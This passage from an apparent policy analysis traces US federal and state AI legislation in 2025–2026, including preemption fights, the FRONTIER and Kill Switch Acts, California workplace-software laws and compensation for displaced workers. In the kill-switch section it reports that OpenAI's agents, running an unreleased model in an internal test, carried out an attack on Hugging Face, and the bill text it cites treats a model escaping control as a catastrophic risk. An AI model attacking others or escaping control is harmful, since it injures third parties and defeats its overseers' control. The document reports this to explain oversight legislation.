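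The moratorium's sponsors twice attached it to a bill that had to pass, without offering anything substantial to the people who would lose protection, and it failed both times. This is evidence that a popular or necessary bill cannot always get a provision through when many organised groups stand to lose from it. It does not show that narrow bills generally do better than broad ones, because the two votes differed in more than breadth, with the TAKE IT DOWN Act adding protection and the moratorium removing it. Some senators may also have objected on principle to overriding the states, or to doing so in the middle of the night, and would have voted the same way whatever compensation was offered.

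### Pressure on the states without a statute

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to counter state AI laws. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the commerce secretary to identify state laws that conflict with national AI policy and withhold some broadband money from the states that have them. The order tied broadband money to state AI laws without a vote in Congress, after the Senate had refused to do so in July.

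An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make one harder to keep, as Colorado found when the Justice Department moved to join xAI's lawsuit. The order also required the president's advisers to write recommendations for Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026 as the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the framework covers seven policy areas, and in it the White House asks Congress to override certain state laws.

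Unlike the moratorium, the framework proposed federal legislation alongside the limit on states. EPIC still called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Two days earlier, Blackburn had published a discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) found that her draft generally reflected the same priorities as the framework but differed on copyright and developers' liability. The draft also proposed to repeal Section 230, which protects websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn had abandoned a bare moratorium, but by then she was willing to write a national AI bill that offered more to creators and to people harmed by AI.

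The order's other main instruction went to the FTC, which voted 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the agency would use it against companies that distort an AI system's answers to serve undisclosed aims. On the FTC's theory, Section 5 conflicts with, and therefore overrides, a state law that pushes companies to alter a model's output for the state's own purposes. The agency's main example was Colorado's 2024 act, which the state had already replaced in May.

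In its comments, EPIC disputed that obeying a state law could count as deceiving customers. EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the statement, arguing that the agency cannot displace state laws that Congress has left alone and would end up judging which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF had also opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, partly because of its expected effect on speech, but this time its objection matched the interests of state governments, which have lawyers and votes in Congress.

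None of these measures had the force of a statute by late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). By then, Democrats had won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading House bill on frontier AI was being reworked to override only state laws weaker than the bill itself.

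## The Great American AI Act and its division into separate bills

In 2025 Republicans twice tried to override state AI laws while offering almost nothing to the people those laws protected. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for outside audits of the largest developers and programmes for research, schools and job training. By late July the sponsors had divided it into separate bills. The sponsors, the Congress and most of the provisions stayed the same, so this case comes closer than any other to a direct test of what happens when a comprehensive bill is split.

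### What the draft offered each group

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has separate titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its heaviest duties would have applied to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, the same threshold California uses. Each would have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as foreseeable risks that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, by helping with a weapon, acting without human oversight or escaping control.

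Licensed auditors would have checked each large developer every six months, with full access to its records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, so a 30-day violation could have cost a company $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million under California's SB 53.

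| Group | What it would have gained | What it would have given up |
|---|---|---|
| Largest frontier developers | Three years without state laws on AI development | Freedom from compulsory audits, and up to $1 million a day per violation |
| Smaller developers | The same freeze | Little, since the heaviest duties started at $500 million in revenue |
| State governments | Power to enforce the federal rules | Their own laws on how companies build models |
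| Safety advocates | Audits nationwide and protection for whistleblowers | State frontier laws, and the chance to pass stricter ones |
| Workers | Labour-market data, training and new disclosures about layoffs | Little directly |
| Schools and researchers | Scholarships, teacher training and research programmes | Almost nothing |

The freeze covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, and left states free to regulate how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the laws it would have overridden include a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarks in AI-generated content. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".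 Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override them, but Roll Call found nothing in the text to distinguish federalising a law from preempting it.

The audits and the freeze would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. That gave safety advocates some assurance, because developers could not count on keeping the freeze after the audits lapsed, though Congress could still have voted to renew only the freeze.

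The draft offered workers less than the table may suggest. It would have helped Congress anticipate job losses, but would have paid nothing to the people who lost their jobs. Its "Worker Protections and Adjustment Assistance" part would have changed the federal law on layoff notices and commissioned forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI. On adjustment assistance, it offered only a study of a possible programme, and a later section asked for a report on policy options. The only section title in that part that mentions any payment is for a prize competition for forecasters. Trahan had written in May that Congress did nothing in 2020 when a clothing factory closed in Haverhill, Massachusetts, and she presented AI as a comparable threat to workers.

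### Who rejected it

House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it came out. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, a Democratic group that had spent months on its own proposals, said in its *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". It added that many of the organisations it had consulted did not consider the draft even a basis for discussion.

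Safety groups had asked for audits for years, but most opposed the draft. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". That same week, ARI had started an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state against a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk, but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

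Part of the reason is that states had already begun to provide what the draft offered. A few days earlier, Illinois legislators had passed a bill with annual audits. Suppose an advocate valued the federal audits at 6, existing state laws at 4, and the laws states would probably pass over the next three years at 3. Giving up the state laws in exchange for the federal audits would have left that advocate 1 worse off. A year earlier, before New York and Illinois had acted, the same offer might have looked generous.

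Unions also rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Washington Examiner counted labour among the opponents, along with civil society and industry groups. The draft explicitly left state labour law alone, so unions had less to fear from the freeze than safety advocates did. The draft's thin workforce title seems to explain their opposition better, though unions may also have wanted states to stay free to regulate the development of systems that replace workers.

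State legislators were the best-organised opponents. On 16 June, 203 of them from 42 states wrote to Congress asking it to remove the preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. The clause was limited to laws on development, but the legislators expected technology companies to cite it in court against other state laws too. Doug Fiefia, who signed the letter and whose Utah bill the White House had helped to stop, later said of the freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

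A day after the legislators wrote, Massachusetts groups including Common Cause and the Disability Law Center also sent Trahan a letter. She responded to such criticism by saying that states would keep their authority over discrimination, deception and consumer harm. Her concession on state laws won her the Republican support in Washington that a bipartisan bill needs, but it put her support among Democrats in Massachusetts at risk.

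Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, called the draft one of the most serious federal attempts so far to set up a national framework. *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (Maldonado, 2026) supported the draft's audits and national standard, provided Congress got the details right. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. The White House, whose support the sponsors would eventually need, had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

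### Why the sponsors split it

A House bill that covers several subjects may go to several committees, and any of them can hold it up. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the Great American AI Act would have gone to as many as eight committees because it covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, teacher training, workforce programmes and frontier safety.

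If each of the eight committees had an 80% chance of approving its part, whatever the others did, the chance that all eight would approve would be 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. If the sponsors filed the parts separately, each part would still have an 80% chance, and one reluctant chair would stop only one of them. The 80% figure is invented, and committees do not act independently, but the calculation shows why a bill can be too broad for Congress even if nobody objects to its contents.

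The sponsors split the draft into 11 bills, by Saxena's count. Saxena first says that all 11 cleared the House Science Committee in July, but later says that only the bills belonging to that committee did. None had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" at a broadband conference.

The sponsors put the safety duties and the preemption clause into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with the four colleagues who had backed the draft. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the Speaker sent it to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, so even the reduced bill had to satisfy two chairs. With the invented probabilities above, its chance would be 64%. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce, but neither has a leadership role there, as IAPP's *A view from DC* points out, so they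 could ask for a hearing but could not schedule one.

This split followed committee boundaries, whereas in the earlier example of testing and audits, splitting helped because it divided the opponents. The research programmes, which cost each taxpayer very little and had no organised opposition, moved first. The states and safety groups had objected mainly to preemption, which the sponsors left in the same bill as the audits. Splitting therefore removed the delay caused by committees but did little to resolve the conflict over state law.

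Dividing the act also weakened it as a bargain, because a member who wanted money for a research programme could vote for that bill without accepting a limit on state laws. Obernolte hoped that Energy and Commerce would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, after which the House could combine the bills into one for a floor vote in December. That would have tied the funding to the limit on state laws again, since members would have voted on something much like the original draft after separate committees had approved its parts.

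### What the sponsors changed in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act also revised the June draft. After seven weeks of collecting objections, the sponsors changed both the duties and the preemption clause. The table compares the draft with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the sponsors' account of it in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
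|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Laws specifically on AI development | New duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Duration of preemption | Three years | No end date |
| Developers that must publish safety plans | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Outside checks | Every six months | Yearly audit, plus continuous assessment of the very largest |
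| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Commerce secretary, for up to 90 days at a time |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Included | Not included |

The new threshold covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A start-up with revenue of $100 million a year and $2 billion of AI spending over three years would have been exempt from the main duties in the draft but not from those in the FRONTIER Act. Continuous assessment applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

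Narrowing the preemption clause won over some critics. The sponsors exempted state laws on the use of AI, on children and on government purchasing, along with laws that apply to businesses generally. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft because it would have barred states from passing even light transparency rules. The group called the revised bill "the best proposal (so far)", according to *ICYMI*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock, who had thought the draft would do more harm than good, described the new version as the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere.

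*What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, collects praise from nine organisations. It leaves out anyone who still objected, but the changes of position are real, and those who changed gave the narrower clause as a reason. In the earlier illustration, the exchange left an advocate 1 worse off. If the narrower clause let the advocate keep future state laws worth 2, the exchange would leave them 1 better off. The narrower clause changed how much each group would lose. Splitting the draft could not have had this effect, because the bill still joined preemption to audits.

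ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objects that preemption would begin immediately, while the new market for auditors would take years to develop. Developers would have up to a year to publish their first safety plans and hire an auditor, and during that time states could not enforce the laws that the bill replaces. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which praised the bill, also wanted state laws to survive until their federal replacements were ready. This is the commitment problem again, because states would give up their laws first and have to trust the Commerce Department to deliver the replacements.

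This is worse because the FRONTIER Act has no end date. The audits and the freeze in the June draft would both have expired unless a later Congress renewed them, but under the FRONTIER Act a later Congress could repeal the audits and leave the limit on states in place. ARI also complained that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. Committee jurisdiction may be the reason, because an earlier whistleblower bill by Obernolte went to the Education and Workforce Committee, which never took it up for amendment.

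ARI also objects that developers would make the initial decision to release a risky model. The bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. For example, a model with anticipated benefits of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $10 billion. It would pass even if the developer and its customers got most of the benefits and other people bore most of the risk. An outside verifier would check the developer's judgement at the very largest companies.

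### The Hugging Face attack and the kill switch

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Obernolte and Trahan announced the FRONTIER Act the same day, so they must have written most of it before they knew of OpenAI's role. Several supporters mentioned or alluded to the attack in arguing for the bill, and Trahan said Congress had to act "before the next major incident".

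Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917). Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill as creating a single power and the duties needed to support it. Companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and companies that defied an emergency order could face penalties of $20 million a day. California had dropped a similar shutdown duty between SB 1047 and SB 53, but after the attack Lieu and Moran proposed one for the whole country.

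The Kill Switch Act is a narrow bill, written quickly in response to an incident it might not have covered. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing, but OpenAI's agents were using an unreleased model in an internal test. The FRONTIER Act fits the case better, because it counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, and its emergency orders can stop a company from using a model internally.

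The two bills also overlap. The FRONTIER Act would make the commerce secretary's orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lieu's bill, which was referred to the committee that oversees Homeland Security, would give that department a similar power. If the House passed both as written, it would have to decide which department could stop a model, and either choice would take some authority from a committee chair. Splitting the subject among bills postpones this decision until they reach the floor.

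### Waiting for the election

In September, warnings from the leaders of AI companies increased the pressure on Congress as members were about to leave to campaign. Sam Liccardo, who represents much of Silicon Valley, and 106 other House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo thought that disclosure and outside audits could pass quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported them. Johnson answered calls for a slowdown by saying of the companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down" (NPR, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, via WYSO).

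The same report says that Democrats appeared ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. That was reasonable. Suppose that passing a bill with a ceiling on state laws was worth 4 to a Democrat in September. After a victory in November, the party might pass a bill with a floor instead, worth 6, and after a defeat it would have to accept the ceiling. If the delay reduced either value by 1, waiting would be worth 5 after a victory and 3 after a defeat, so it would be the better choice if the chance of victory was above one half.

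Alesina and Drazen's war of attrition is similar, except that here both sides knew the date on which one of them would probably gain strength. The September letter still fits this, because Democrats could demand a vote, take credit for asking, and lose little if Johnson refused.

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in November, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that removed a large concession, so the bill would now override only state laws that protect people less than it does.

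### What a federal floor would cost the industry

In a hypothetical example, the strictness of three states' rules for developers is scored from 0 to 10, and a federal standard is set at 6.

| | State with a strict law | State with a light law | State with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Federal ceiling at 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Federal floor at 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so in practice it has to satisfy the strictest state. Without a federal law, it has to meet a standard of 8. A federal ceiling would reduce this to 6, which is the main thing the industry wants from preemption. A floor would leave it at 8. The developer would have fewer different laws to deal with, but any state could still raise the standard for everyone.

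Replacing the ceiling with a floor could turn the bargain into a loss for developers. If the audits cost them 3 and a single national standard saved them 5, they would gain 2 from the original bargain. If a floor saved them only 1, they would lose 2. The trade group CCIA was not among the organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the bill, even when it still had a ceiling. Its president, Matt Schruers, said on 1 December that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not", and a floor would not create one.

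A floor also requires somebody to decide which law is more protective. That is easy when two laws differ only in a deadline. It is harder if a state requires faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal law, because a court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide. The outline does not settle every such dispute, and companies and states would both have reason to litigate.

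The people who opposed the June draft gain most from the change. A state could keep audits stricter than the federal ones. Fiefia's bill might survive in Utah if its duties were at least as strong as the federal ones, although the White House could still oppose it. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has argued for much the same arrangement, in which Congress matches the strongest state protections and courts resolve direct conflicts.

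Republicans can still stop the bill. Even with all 56 Democratic senators, the Democrats would need at least four Republicans to end debate in the Senate. President Trump could also veto the bill, and an override would take about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every Democrat voted for it. The election gave Democrats control of what the House votes on, but to enact a federal floor they still need support from Republicans who wanted a ceiling.

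Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to her changes, which would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build new models. His name on the original bill had shown Republicans that they could support mandatory audits. A bill without his name may satisfy more Democrats but be less likely to become law in 2027 or 2028.

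### The rival packages and the last weeks of the session

Obernolte and Lieu had already sponsored another package, the American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516), introduced on 27 April 2026. It combines more than 20 earlier proposals in six titles, including one to support AI whistleblowers. No committee had marked it up by late November. It came from the leaders of a bipartisan House task force and contained mostly existing proposals, so it should have been one of the easier packages to pass. Its lack of progress suggests that the conflict over state laws was not the only obstacle, and that House leaders gave none of these bills much priority.

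Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act proposed to repeal Section 230, which would have added most large internet companies to the bill's opponents. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* reported that she had not formally introduced the bill and that it was unlikely to advance as written. The law firm expected its provisions on child safety, model evaluation and training data to reappear in narrower bills.

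| Package | Sponsors | Main contents | Progress in the House or Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Frontier audits, workforce, research, freeze on state development laws | Split; some bills cleared the Science Committee |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Obernolte (R), Lieu (D) | More than 20 earlier proposals | No committee markup |
| Trump America AI Act | Blackburn (R) | Creators, children, liability, national rules | Discussion draft only |

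Of the three packages, only the one that its sponsors divided had made any progress through committee. This is some evidence that splitting helps, although the parts that advanced were those that caused the least conflict. Three packages are also too few to separate the effect of splitting from the effect of having active sponsors.

Obernolte still hoped to pass the summer legislation before the new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti on the session's last weeks. His incentives had reversed since September, as Republicans could now expect a better bill from the outgoing House than from its successor. Democrats had even less reason to hurry. Lieu, whom Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post in the House, wanted a vote on his Kill Switch Act in the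 same weeks. He said he would reject any bill that made federal standards a ceiling, and he was drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure.

After a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China, Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported a much narrower measure, which would add limits on AI chip exports to the annual defence bill. The limits put most of their cost on a few chip companies and take no power from the states.

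The next House will face the same committee boundaries. Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, which might have handled a comprehensive bill in one place. Some incoming Democratic committee chairs lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that, at a public discussion on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any legislation would be. Separate bills that Congress has not enacted by 3 January, including those the Science Committee approved, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

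## Displaced workers: protections, bargains and compensation

The workforce title of the Great American AI Act offered studies and training but no money for lost wages. American workers have gained more from California's legislature, which gave them some rights against automated management, and from employers they could threaten with a strike. Those gains have had little to do with AI safety law so far.

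### California's two "No Robo Bosses" bills

Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote SB 813, also wrote two bills on software used to manage people, both sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions. Newsom vetoed one, SB 7, in October 2025, two weeks after he signed SB 53, and signed the other, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Both bills cover automated decision systems, meaning software whose scores, classifications or recommendations assist or replace human judgement about people. One example is a program that flags employees for poor attendance.

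SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers about such software 30 days before using it for almost any decision about them, including pay, shifts and promotion. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) lists about 70 opponents, including local chambers of commerce, grocers, car washes, hospitals, Uber and several associations of county governments, but no frontier developer. The bill also covered public employers, so the counties had the same reason to object as the grocers.

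The employers' coalition complained that the definition included software that merely "assists" with minor decisions such as scheduling. It also objected to notices for independent contractors and to workers' right to sue. It opposed a right for workers to correct their data because a worker could claim that every late arrival was an error. The Assembly had removed the rights to sue and to correct data by the final vote, so those two objections were out of date. In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom criticised "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". CalChamber (2025), the state chamber of commerce, thanked him and asked for a "targeted approach".

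McNerney's second bill also started broad. The version described in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) would have limited the use of personal data to set pay, banned predictions of workers' behaviour and let workers sue. Employers said they understood the concern about unfair automated firing but objected that the bill was "not tailored to those scenarios". The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), is tailored to unfair automated firing.

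| | SB 7 (vetoed in 2025) | SB 947 (signed in 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has rights | Employees, independent contractors and, for one notice, job applicants | Employees |
| Notice | 30 days before first use, and after a dismissal or disciplinary decision | Only after a dismissal or disciplinary decision |
| Dismissal or discipline by software alone | Banned | Banned |
| Human check where software is the main basis | Reviewer examines the output and gathers any other relevant information | Reviewer corroborates the decision, using the software's own data or other information |
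| Customer ratings | Never the only or main input | No limit |
| Worker's access to data | Copy of the last 12 months | Description of the data |
| Fine | $500 | $500 per violation |

Dropping the advance notice met Newsom's main objection and spared every employer some paperwork. Dropping independent contractors helped a smaller group of companies, including Uber. McNerney had justified the bill partly by citing an Uber Eats driver whom the company suspended after biased facial recognition software misjudged him. The final law would not protect a driver in that position if he counted as a contractor. Because dropping contractors removed a protection, it is better evidence of the companies' influence than the change to the notices.

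The human check is also weaker than some accounts suggest. The law's text allows reviewers to rely on the data that the software used, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that they must bring their own evidence. If a program reports that an employee is often absent, a reviewer who looks only at the same attendance log may well confirm the report without learning that she was on protected leave, a finding that would bar the reviewer from using the report to fire her. The check applies only when an employer "primarily relies" on software, a phrase that the law does not define, as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) points out. But once someone shows that the employer used such software in the decision, the employer has to prove that it complied or did not primarily rely on the software.

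The Assembly passed SB 7 by 45 to 17 and the narrower SB 947 by 53 to 14. As with Wiener's two safety bills, the broader version already had a majority, and the cuts mattered mainly to the governor.

SB 947 regulates dismissals that software recommends, so a company that replaces its call centre staff with a chatbot complies if a manager makes the decision. SB 951 covers job losses caused by technology. It would originally have required 90 days' notice before any technological displacement. As passed, it adds details to the 60-day notice that California already required for mass layoffs, which National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes as layoffs of 50 or more people within 30 days at a site with at least 75. From January 2027, employers must name the jobs and the type of technology, and put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top,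 according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). A firm of 40 can still replace its whole staff without telling the state, and neither law provides compensation for people who lose their jobs.

Lorena Gonzalez, the union federation's president, welcomed the laws, which her members had asked for, and said they had begun to "put guardrails on AI at work". The record contains no evidence that unions gave or withheld support for SB 53 in return for these laws. The governor signed SB 53 and vetoed SB 7 within two weeks, which suggests that he considered the two bills separately.

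### What unions won by striking

Hollywood's writers and actors negotiated limits on AI in 2023, before any American state had a frontier safety law. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days. Its contract lets studios use AI but not require writers to use it. The contract also removes some of the savings from AI, because a writer who is given an AI draft to work on keeps full pay and credit. For example, if a first script paid $100,000 and a rewrite $40,000, a writer given an AI draft would still be paid $100,000. The guild did not win a ban on training models with members' scripts, and only reserved its right to object.

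The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days. The resulting contract requires studios to get an actor's consent to create or use a digital replica. If the replica performs scenes that would have taken the actor five days to shoot, the studio pays the actor for five days. The protection is weaker for wholly synthetic performers, which are not copies of any particular actor. Studios must notify the union and bargain over them, but there is no actor to ask for consent. About 22% of the members who voted rejected the deal, and AI was one of the main complaints.

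Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts had more leverage, because a few tens of thousands of them could close ports from Maine to Texas. After they struck for three days in October 2024, the International Longshoremen's Association got a six-year contract, which its members ratified in February 2025. It raises base pay from $39 to about $63 an hour, bars fully automated equipment, and ties other new technology to agreed staffing. West Coast dockworkers had made a different bargain in 1960, when they let employers mechanise freely in return for about $5 million a year toward early retirement and guaranteed earnings. The 1960 deal was closer to compensation in the strict sense, because the workers accepted mechanisation in exchange for payment, while the East Coast union kept most of its power to block automation.

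These contracts are easier to enforce than a legislature's promise to pay later, because a union can take a breach to arbitration and strike again when the contract expires. Employers pay, and may pass part of the cost on to audiences and importers. Only people covered by the contract qualify, which leaves out aspiring scriptwriters who never get a first job and nearly everyone in customer service.

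The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, continued to support regulation after it signed its contract. In 2024 it backed AB 2602, a California law that limits vague replica clauses in performers' contracts, and urged Newsom to sign the AI safety bill SB 1047. It supported SB 1047 without any payment to displaced actors, though members may have valued the bill for their own reasons. The dockworkers' contract covers cranes and vehicles, so it gives their union no particular reason to support or oppose rules on frontier models.

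### What companies and members of Congress have proposed

Most proposals for displaced workers either collect information or don't specify who would pay. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025, would require large companies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter on layoffs caused by AI and jobs left unfilled because of it. Reporting unfilled jobs would capture some of the lost hiring that layoff notices miss.

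| Proposal | Who would pay | Who would qualify | Link to safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (Hawley and Warner) | Employers, for the reporting | Nobody receives money | None |
| Workforce title of the Great American AI Act | Taxpayers | People in training programmes | In the June draft, but not in the FRONTIER Act |
| AI Horizon Fund (Senator Mark Kelly) | Leading AI companies | Workers who need retraining, among others | A policy plan, not part of a safety bill |
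| Adjustment assistance for AI displacement (on Anthropic's list of options) | Not settled | Workers whom AI displaces | None |
| Tax on computing power or AI output (on Anthropic's list) | AI companies and their customers | Depends on how Congress spends it | None |
| Public wealth fund (OpenAI) | AI companies and government, on terms still to be agreed | Every citizen | None in law |

Anthropic's October 2025 list, *Preparing for AI's Economic Impact*, sorts policy options by how severe the disruption might be. OpenAI's fund comes from its 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. Paying a dividend to every citizen avoids having to prove that AI caused a particular loss, but it spreads the money thinly. A fund paying out $30 billion a year would give each of 340 million Americans about $88, compared with $30,000 each if the money went only to a million displaced workers.

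Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez came closest to tying workers' interests to safety. Their AI Data Center Moratorium Act of March 2026 would stop new AI data centres until Congress passed national safeguards, including protection for workers. This would give the industry a reason to accept a deal, much as Colorado's deadline did, but the bill provides no compensation.

No AI safety bill has yet won passage by offering payments to displaced workers. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, the EU's AI Act and the Colorado and Connecticut laws included no such payments. South Korea's law combined duties with money, but the money was for the industry. We therefore can't tell from experience whether offering payments to workers would win a safety bill more votes than it would lose.

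### Why a tax on AI profits would not be enough at first

Dario Amodei has said that sharing the gains will involve "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies". Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, work out how large such taxes would have to be to produce a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. In their model, output rises as AI improves, so there is always enough to compensate the losers, but it is difficult to collect it from the right people.

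The model divides workers by their relation to AI. Some do work that AI can replace, such as routine coding or customer service. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to build AI and are also useful elsewhere. The pay of a third group, including doctors and teachers, rises in line with total output, so Jackson and Kanik leave it out of the tax analysis. In one simple version, with one unit of each of the two remaining kinds of labour, equally important in production, and AI that only engineers can build:

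output = √((replaceable workers + AI) × engineers not building AI)

and the quantity of AI is A times the number of engineers who build it. When A is 1, AI is only just worth using, total output is 1 and each group earns 0.50. Above that point, if AI companies compete, replaceable workers earn 1/(2√A) and engineers earn √A/2.

At A = 4, replaceable workers' pay has halved to 0.25, engineers' pay has doubled to 1.00, and output has risen to 1.25. A 25% tax on engineers would raise the 0.25 needed to restore replaceable workers' pay to 0.50. The engineers would keep 0.75, 50% more than they earned before AI.

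| AI productivity (A) | Replaceable workers' pay | Engineers' pay | Tax on engineers that compensates in full | Share of losses that a monopolist's entire profit would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 4% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 21% | 37% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 25% | 77% |
| 9 | 0.17 | 1.50 | 22% | 127% |

The first four columns are for a competitive market, in which AI companies make no profit to tax. The last column, calculated from the model's equations, is for a single AI company that limits output to keep its price up. Its profit covers only a small part of the losses at first, but covers all of them once A reaches about 5.9. At A = 4, a government that took almost all the profit would still need a tax of about 5% on engineers' pay to cover the rest.

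Profit starts so low because the company can charge barely more than AI costs to build, and it sells little while most employers still use people. But every replaceable worker already competes with AI on price, so wages fall for all of them, including those who haven't been replaced yet. A tax on AI profits would therefore raise the least money when the first displaced workers asked for help.

If the aim is to restore the replaceable workers' old pay, the required tax on engineers rises to a peak of 25% in this example and then falls, because engineers' pay eventually grows much faster than the losses. If the aim is to preserve the replaceable workers' share of total income, the tax has to keep rising. Retraining also has a limited effect in the model. A coder who becomes an engineer earns more, but the gap does not shrink for those who remain coders, because the ratio between the two groups'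 pay depends only on how productive AI is.

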